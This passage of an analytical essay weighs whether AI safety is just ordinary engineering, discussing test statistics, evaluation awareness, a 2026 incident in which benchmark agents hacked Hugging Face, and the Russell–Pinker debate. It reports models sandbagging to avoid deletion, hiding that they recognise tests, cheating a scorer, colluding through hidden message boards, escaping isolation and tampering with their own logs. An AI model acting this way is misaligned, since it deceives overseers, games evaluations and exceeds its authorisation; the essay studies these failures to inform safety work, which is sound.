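Software developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run many copies of a model at once. Suppose each trial takes 40 hours, about as long as Astra's attacks on AISI's simulated network. Then 300,000 trials would take 12 million hours, or nearly 1,400 years, if run one after another, but ten thousand copies running at once would finish in fifty days. However, if a trial fails and the developers fix the fault by retraining, they have a new model and, strictly speaking, have to start the trials again.

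The calculation so far treats every failure as final. To represent LeCun's view, we need a second number, *q*, the chance that nobody can recover from a given failure. Suppose developers need to see twenty failures to find all the faults that matter. The chance that at least one of the twenty is unrecoverable is 1 − (1 − *q*)^20. If *q* is one in a million, this is 0.002 per cent, and trial and error is an excellent method. If *q* is 1 per cent, it is about 18 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what LeCun and Yudkowsky disagree about. LeCun thinks *q* stays tiny while people learn, whereas Yudkowsky thinks it jumps towards 1 once a machine is powerful enough. Testing harmless models improves the estimate of *p* but gives hardly any information about *q*.

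### When failures aren't independent

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each use is independent of the others, which isn't true of copies of the same model. For a thousand copies, a failure rate of one in a thousand could mean that each copy has its own small chance of going wrong, or that there is one chance in a thousand of an event that makes them all go wrong together. The average number of failures is one in both cases. In the first case, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure, probably involving only a copy or two. In the second, the chance is 0.1 per cent, but all thousand copies fail at once. People should prefer the second case if any single failure would be fatal, and the first if they can cope with one rogue copy but not with a thousand.

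Test scores don't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. Narayanan gives the example of an agent with 70 per cent accuracy. It may always succeed on the same 70 per cent of its tasks, so a company can safely use it for those. Or it may have a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task on any day, which makes it nearly useless for automation. None of the agent benchmarks his team looked at distinguished between the two.

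The failure rate also depends on who chooses the occasion. Users who want a model to misbehave will search for a request that makes it do so. A model that was waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave would pass every test and then fail in the one use that mattered. Even 300,000 trials without a failure would be no evidence that a model was not doing this.

That last possibility differs from the Comet's misleading fatigue test and the CoinRun agent that had only seen coins on the right. Those tests misled people because conditions changed, which engineers can address by testing under more conditions. More varied tests help less if the system can tell a test from real use.

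### Models that recognise a test

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It complicated an otherwise very good result in a study published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception.

The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes an attempt to reduce "covert actions", which include lying, withholding information, secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers wrote a short set of rules against such behaviour and trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about the rules before acting. They used both fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, and included ordinary requests so that the models wouldn't become too cautious to be helpful. They then tested the models in 26 set-ups covering more than 180 environments, many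 of them quite unlike those used in training.

Covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. That is a reduction of about thirtyfold, although at 0.4 per cent a thousand independent uses would still produce at least one covert action 98 per cent of the time. (The tests were designed to tempt the models, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.)

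The trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning, and rarer when they added more. So some of the improvement may have come from models that had learned to behave well when they thought they were being tested. It is hard to say how much of the improvement would remain when a model has no reason to suspect a test.

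Two further experiments in the study suggest that a fix may not last. In the first, the researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a future system, then applied the safety training. This suppressed the sabotage, but the right prompts could bring it back. In the second, they took a model that had already had the safety training and trained it further purely for performance, and its covert actions increased again. Chen and colleagues had left open whether their automated fixes would survive that kind of training, and in this experiment the fix only partly survived.

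Some models have acted on what they know about a test without being told to protect themselves. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test from the same collaboration in which o3 found a note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. It worked out the right answers, then submitted enough wrong ones to fail.

Models can tell tests from real use better than chance, but not perfectly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 746 records of AI at work, 413 from tests and the rest from real use. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about where each record came from, and the record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The measure is how often a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models ranged from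 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's others.

These figures measure what a model can do when someone asks it. They don't show whether it would raise the question unprompted or act differently because of the answer. They also depend on which records are used. Li and colleagues found that every model they tried judged real conversations written by Claude models to be more natural than those written by other models, and that a careless mixture of records could change which model scored highest.

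A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. O'Brien reports that in AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar gap in six smaller models whose weights are public. In each, a simple measurement of internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones fairly well. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would show any.

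Suppose a model misbehaves in one real use out of a thousand. If it can't recognise tests, it has a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. If it recognises 80 per cent of them and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 600 can expose the problem, and its chance of passing all 3,000 rises to 55 per cent. If it recognises every test and behaves perfectly in them, it will always pass.

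The evidence for this pessimistic case is mixed. Heidari and colleagues review experiments in which editing remarks about testing into or out of a model's reasoning had little effect on its behaviour. In other experiments they review, awareness of being tested made a model refuse harmful requests more often. Li and colleagues note that a model may even behave worse when it thinks nothing is real, which would make it look more dangerous in tests than it is. Developers also have remedies to try. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside testers can no longer rely on watching what models do and need access to their internal workings. But testers have to solve the problem of models recognising tests before they can use the large numbers of trials that make software convenient to test.

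### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, and had agents (running copies of the models) working on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they found ways to leave each other messages on a shared internal service, got onto the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

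METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the two organizations identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. The failures were far from independent, because whatever one agent discovered became available to the rest.

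OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. Most of the agents had already got their answers by cheating, but they had read that the benchmark's scorer also checks whether a solution used the intended method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's own version of the scorer didn't check the method, so the break-in couldn't have raised their scores.

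Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity brought down the shared service. Security staff closed the holes they knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. The people in charge of the repair didn't realise what the messages meant. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new message board and got back onto the internet.

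The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced on the 16th that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On the 19th an alarm about unusual activity inside OpenAI led to an investigation, which traced the attack to OpenAI's own agents a day later.

OpenAI then locked away the research model's weights and delayed its largest training runs. It isolated its test environments better and required monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever they train or take tests with tools. It is also changing what it rewards, so that a model earns credit for stopping when it recognises that a task is broken or impossible.

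A defender of the practical version, such as LeCun, could cite this incident as a strong example of a crash that teaches engineers something. A serious fault appeared in a system that wasn't capable of a catastrophe, the victims recovered, and the company worked out the causes and published them. Some of the fixes already existed. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this benchmark more than a hundredfold. It also concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Some of the agents also refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

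But OpenAI had the safeguards because it had customers, and it hadn't used them in an internal test that no customer would see. Premise 4 gives us reason to expect careful work on the product, but no particular reason to expect the same care with a research model that the company never meant to sell. That research model did most of the damage. The finding about the monitor also deserves some caution, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation, and a detector tuned on a known attack ought to detect it.

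Yudkowsky's side can point out that the agents' behaviour came back within days of a repair that seemed to have stopped it, much as the MIRI essay warned about first patches. The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. They did this to fool an automatic scorer, but a human investigator would rely on the same records. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot". It has since shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not keep to what it was authorised to do, so the lessons from the incident had not yet led to a model that reliably does.

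Both readings accept the same facts and differ mostly over whether people can respond to a failure in time. OpenAI took nine days from the first intrusion to discover that its own agents were responsible. That was soon enough because the agents were only trying to get a higher score on a test. Under the company's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In July, the agents took about a day to go from running their first commands on a Hugging Face server to gaining administrator-level control of several of Hugging Face's clusters.

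## If it is one problem, is a special safety concern redundant?

If the reduction argument withstands every objection so far, surviving AI is part of building AI that works. Some supporters of the argument also conclude that nobody needs to worry about survival in particular, which is the redundancy claim. Whether this follows depends on what they mean by calling safety "just a restatement" of ordinary engineering.

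### What "just a restatement" can mean

They may mean that the two problems have the same definition. An AI that works but kills everyone would then be a contradiction in terms, because "works" already includes leaving people alive. But giving a problem a second name doesn't bring anyone closer to solving it. In 2002 the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is equivalent to a fairly simple inequality about the divisors of whole numbers, but nobody has proved the inequality either. The definition also weakens premise 4. If an AI must leave people alive to count as working, a product that sells well and passes its tests may not count, so commercial success no longer shows that companies know how to build a working AI.

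A more plausible meaning is that safety is part of the larger problem of building AI that does what its makers intend, so solving the larger problem would also teach us how to survive AI. But it doesn't follow that anyone has built such an AI. Similarly, a cure for every cancer would cure pancreatic cancer, but it can't help patients until someone finds it.

A problem that is part of a larger one therefore stays unsolved until someone solves the larger problem or finds a separate and perhaps much easier solution to the smaller one. For example, a developer might keep a badly motivated system from killing anyone by restricting what it can reach, or by not switching it on. If powerful AI is likely to arrive before anyone has finished learning how to motivate it, the fact that safety is part of that larger problem is a reason to work on survival directly. Only the strong version of the reduction,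 that a badly motivated AI can't be powerful, avoids this conclusion.

In computer science, problem X reduces to problem Y if a method for solving Y also gives a method for solving X. Apart from the work of translating between them, X is then no harder than Y. Both may still be hard, and computer scientists often use reductions to show that a problem is hard, since if X is hard and reduces to Y, then Y must be hard too. A pessimist who accepts that AI safety reduces to building AI that works can argue the same way. If surviving AI is extremely difficult, then building AI that really does what its makers intend must be at least as difficult, and today's products don't show that anyone can do it. An optimist reasons in the other direction, from the success of those products to the conclusion that safety is achievable too. The reduction alone can't settle which of them is right.

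Someone who says that safety is ordinary engineering may mean only that the same methods solve both the problem of making AI safe and the problem of making it work. That is partly true, since Chen and colleagues' automated researchers reduced known faults with ordinary training, but somebody still has to apply the methods. Drug companies develop treatments for rare and common diseases with the same chemistry and the same kinds of trial. Yet in the decade before 1983, they brought fewer than ten treatments for rare diseases to the American market, because so few patients would buy them. Congress then offered tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales, and companies have since developed hundreds. AI companies may likewise have the methods to fix faults that their customers don't mind, but lack a reason to use them.

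The claim may also be that safety is no harder than the rest of AI. That is less comforting than it sounds, because building capable AI took some seventy years of research and many failures. If making AI safe is equally hard, someone has to do a comparable amount of work on it, perhaps without being able to learn from the worst failures, because people might not survive them.

### Russell's bridges and Pinker's

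Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. In an interview, he proposed that researchers stop defining their field as only making machines better at decisions. Civil engineers, he said, don't call their work "building bridges that don't fall down", because obviously nobody wants a bridge to fall down. He wanted AI researchers to think the same way about making systems act as people want. But he added that this was a difficult, unsolved problem that the field had so far left off its research agenda.

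Pinker quoted the line about bridges in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In the extract Popular Science published as *We're told to fear robots*, it comes just after his claim that AI is like any other technology. He adds that, according to Russell, AI that is beneficial rather than dangerous is simply AI, but he leaves out the remark about the unsolved problem. Russell was telling his colleagues what they ought to be doing, but Pinker uses his words to describe what they already do.

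Pinker knew that Russell was worried. In a letter published in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he defends counting Russell among the experts who dismiss the existential threat. He says that Russell, like others who spread fear of AI, imagines an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then announces that we must have safeguards. "Well, yes; that's the point", he writes. He argues that nobody would build a machine that cared only about paper clips, and that even his Cuisinart food processor has a safety guard.

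The two men debated the question in a podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), where Pinker quoted the line about bridges back to Russell. He said that engineers don't design a car only to go from A to B as fast as possible, since they also install brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. Drivers would pay for brakes anyway, but catalytic converters do nothing for the driver. American carmakers fitted them widely only from the 1975 model year, to meet exhaust limits that followed from a 1970 law. Pinker could reply that such laws are part of how societies normally develop technology. But then the normal process includes people who treat safety as a special concern and force an industry to deal with it, so its good results don't show that we can do without those people.

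Russell complained that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean that a machine always behaves as we would wish. Under that definition, he said, there is no problem, but the definition is no help in building such a machine. He also thought that giving a machine many goals instead of one made no difference. A thousand goals still amount to a single ranking of possible futures, and the list will leave something out. Nobody lists the colour of the sky as a human value, because nobody is thinking of changing it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

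Russell said that a culture of safety consists of pointing out how designs can fail. A nuclear engineer, for example, asks what would happen if the molten sodium in one set of pipes met the water in another, so that designers can prevent it. He compared solving the control problem without mentioning it to the attitude of the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl, which kept insisting that nothing bad was happening. Pinker replied that he favoured testing systems and anticipating how they might fail, and conceded that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. But he thought some scenarios, such as an AI that gives everyone tumours to study cancer, were too far-fetched to belong in ordinary safety work.

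Their forecasts were surprisingly similar. Russell didn't think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either find out how to make AI safe or put strong restrictions on it. But this forecast depends on people heeding the warnings, so it doesn't make a special concern for safety redundant, just as the good record of bridges is no reason to dismiss the inspectors if bridges stay up partly because inspectors worry about them.

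Russell also accepts much of premise 4. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he imagines a household robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and cooks the cat. One or two such incidents would stop people buying the robots, so their makers have a huge economic incentive to get the machines' values right. He didn't know, though, whether values good enough for one system would still be good enough for a more intelligent one.

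### When every part works

Pinker wanted people to test any system thoroughly before giving it control of anything. Russell doubted that testing could give much confidence, and mentioned Intel's Pentium chip, whose arithmetic fault had been missed by billions of test calculations. (He remembered the fault as being in multiplication, but the famous 1994 fault was in division.) A mathematical proof could have caught it, because a correct answer depends only on what happens inside the chip. Russell thought AI would be far harder to verify, because people care about how the algorithm and the world behave together.

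Safety engineers have long made a similar distinction. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, separates reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that something will meet its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, and it is a property of a whole system in its surroundings rather than of any one part. A chemical plant that turns out its product year after year while releasing poison is reliable but unsafe. A valve that often jams shut is unreliable, but it is still safe if no harm results when it is shut.

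One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost on 3 December 1999. The craft sent no data during its descent, so investigators worked out the most probable cause from its design and from tests. Each of its three legs had a sensor to detect touchdown. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and the jolt could make a sensor briefly signal a landing. The software wasn't supposed to act on the sensors until the craft was 40 metres from the surface, but it kept a record of the false signal. At 40 metres, that record made the software turn off the engines. The lander would then have fallen and hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour.

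Engineers knew that the sensors could give false signals, but the software's requirements didn't mention them. In Leveson's analysis, the legs and the software both met their specifications, and the accident came from an interaction between them that the designers hadn't allowed for. The usual reliability calculation doesn't cover this kind of accident. If the legs, the sensors and the software each have a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all three work is 0.999³, or about 99.7 per cent. The remaining 0.3 per cent is the chance that at least one part fails, but this accident didn't require any part to fail. One ground test might have exposed the problem, but someone had wired the sensors wrongly. Engineers corrected the wiring but didn't repeat the part of the test in which the legs unfolded.

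A defender of the reduction can fairly say that this case supports their view, because the lander didn't work as NASA intended. The case shows that a safe system needs more than reliable parts, but it doesn't show that a system can do its whole job and still be unsafe. The chemical plant comes closer to showing that, because its owners get the product they want while other people suffer the harm. Pinker might say that a plant that poisons its neighbours is badly engineered, and many engineers would agree, but the owners can still sell its product.

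Leveson has described how the US Air Force built its first long-range missiles in the 1950s without making anyone specifically responsible for safety. Every designer, manager and engineer shared the responsibility, as was usual at the time, which is roughly what the redundancy claim recommends. Within eighteen months of 71 Atlas F missiles becoming operational, four had blown up in their silos during tests. The designers of one silo's elevator had thought only about raising a fuelled missile to fire it. In an exercise, the crew had to lower the missile with the fuel still in it, and it fell. Many of the problems lay where one team's work met another's, so an engineer could do his own job carefully and miss them. The Air Force responded by making system safety a separate discipline, with people whose job was to start from the possible accidents and work back to the design.

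Bridge builders didn't leave safety entirely to the designers either. In 1970, two steel box-girder bridges collapsed during construction, one at Milford Haven in Wales and the other in Melbourne, killing 39 people in total. A British government committee then recommended that engineers from outside the design team check the design of such bridges and the method of putting them up. Civil engineers may consider safety part of building bridges, but some of them check other engineers' work for a living.

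These precedents favour a separate safety function, but not necessarily one that looks like current AI safety research. On a mailing list for system safety specialists, Les Chambers (2024), in *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, complained that AI companies were ignoring fifty years of work on engineering safety-critical systems. He was reacting to a talk in which Russell said he had no idea how to stop an AI from misbehaving when nobody knows how it does what it does. Peter Ladkin (2024), replying under the same heading, was more admiring of Russell but pointed out that "safety" has two meanings here. The list's specialists deal with functional safety, which roughly means that a control system does its protective job, such as closing a valve in time. Russell's subject covers all the social effects of AI, including its military uses. Traditional methods may help a great deal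 with the narrower problem and much less with the wider one. They also work best when engineers understand the machine, an understanding Russell said they lacked.

### What separate safety work can cost

Critics of a special safety effort have good reason to argue that, if making AI safe overlaps with making it work, people who work on safety will sometimes make AI more capable and so bring the danger closer. The standard example is the training on human preferences that turned GPT-3 into a saleable assistant. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of this method in 2017. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgements about which of two short clips looked better. They were partly motivated by safety. The method later helped make ChatGPT a success, and some people in the field think it did more to speed up AI than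 to make it safe. Christiano has defended the work, arguing that others would soon have done the same and that researchers had to try simple methods before they could study harder problems.

Such work is worth doing if it brings safety knowledge forward by more than it brings dangerous AI forward. Let T be the number of years until someone builds an AI that could kill everyone, and R the number of years until people know how to make such an AI survivable. The margin is T − R, and if it is negative, the danger arrives first. Research that brings the dangerous AI forward by *a* years and the safety knowledge forward by *b* years increases the margin by *b* − *a*. Suppose T is 10 and R is 12, so the margin is −2. A result with *a* = 1 and *b* = 4 raises the margin to 1. A result with *a* = 3 and *b* = 2 lowers it to −3, even though it advances safety.

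If *a* always equalled *b*, no safety research could change the margin. Someone who believed this and still thought AI dangerous could recommend only delay, not technical work. If the overlap is partial, researchers can look for work with a large *b* and a small *a*. *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, gives similar advice, which is to concentrate on what doesn't improve with capability anyway.

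Some people go further and keep their ideas to themselves. One commenter on Aryeh Englander's *On presenting the case for AI risk* complains that Yudkowsky won't discuss possible technical routes to powerful AI for fear of speeding it up. The commenter asks how anyone can solve a technology problem without talking about the technology, and thinks the silence holds back safety research without slowing anyone else. Another reader calls it contradictory to say that Yudkowsky could speed up AI if he wanted to but that his silence delays nothing. That reader has a point, but keeping ideas secret also prevents other people from correcting them.

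Pinker's main complaint in the podcast was that clever people were wasting their talents on exotic scenarios when climate change, nuclear war and pandemics were real and unsolved. He thought some of them justified this by multiplying a tiny probability by the enormous loss of all future generations, a method that could justify any expense. He asked whether we should also take steps against the evolution of toxic killer gerbils that nibble everyone to death. Russell replied that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding such gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether that was a good idea. This answers the comparison, since companies are deliberately making AI more powerful, but it doesn't establish how much to spend on safety or which scenarios deserve study.

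Both men cited nuclear power. Pinker said that exaggerated fear had kept countries from building reactors that would have helped against climate change, and that fear could hold back AI in the same way. Russell said that the industry shrank because of Chernobyl, and that the world missed the benefits because people had paid too little attention to the risks. Both effects are possible, since an accident may frighten the public into rejecting a technology even where it is safe.

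Worry can also come too early to be useful. In Edge's *Defining Intelligence*, Russell himself imagines a health and safety officer forbidding fire to the people who have just invented it, because they might burn their hair or cause global warming. He says a million years ago was too early to worry about global warming, but about a hundred years ago would have been the right time to start developing wind and solar power. He doesn't think it is too early to worry about AI. He found his colleagues' reasons for ignoring the problem of control so weak that they looked like a defensive reaction, though he says he keeps asking himself whether he is the one who is wrong.

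A separate field can also lose touch with the people who build things. Englander mostly talks to engineers who work on military, space and public health systems, where nobody will use a machine that isn't extremely reliable. He starts with faults in present systems, such as unexpected side effects and the difficulty of testing, and mentions catastrophe only at the end. He gets almost no resistance this way, and his listeners often see for themselves that the same problems would be worse in a more powerful AI. When he begins with the distant future, people think of science fiction and stop listening. He acknowledges that his evidence is anecdotal and suspects that researchers at a commercial start-up would be harder to persuade. But it suggests that treating safety as part of the job can be a good way to get engineers to work on it.

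Leveson would largely agree. She wants safety engineers involved from the start, and cites an estimate that 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affect safety are made while a project is still a concept. A safety team that receives a finished design can do little beyond reporting on it. A separate team is also easy to neglect. In 2023 OpenAI set up a group to work on controlling superintelligent AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the group less than a year later. Jan Leike, who had co-led the group, said as he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

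### Auditors and embedded evaluators

These are reasons to organise safety work well, and some of them are reasons to do more of it within ordinary engineering, but they don't make independent checks unnecessary. A company's bookkeeper and its auditor use the same accounting rules, but investors still want an auditor because the bookkeeper works for the people whose figures are in question. Similarly, someone can believe that safe AI and useful AI are one technical problem and still not want the developer to be the only judge of whether that problem has been solved.

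Some measures from 2026 set up such checks. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits of AI developers. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An audit required by law has an advantage over these pledges, which a company can withdraw when they become inconvenient.

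Both kinds of check would make sense even if premise 2 were true and bad motives always showed up as faults in the product, since someone has to notice the faults and be willing to report them. Engineers under pressure to finish a product may fail at either. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators found that NASA's safety staff relied on funding from the shuttle programme they were meant to watch. An AI company's evaluators would be in a similar position if the company paid them, chose what they saw and could dismiss them.

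Evaluators also need to be close enough to the work to recognise a problem. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, the OpenAI staff who repaired the shared service didn't realise what the agents' messages meant. An evaluator who worked there every day and had no deadline might have asked about the messages, while an auditor who visited once a year probably wouldn't have seen them. Even the evaluator could only have asked OpenAI to stop the test, unless the company had agreed beforehand to let an outsider stop it.
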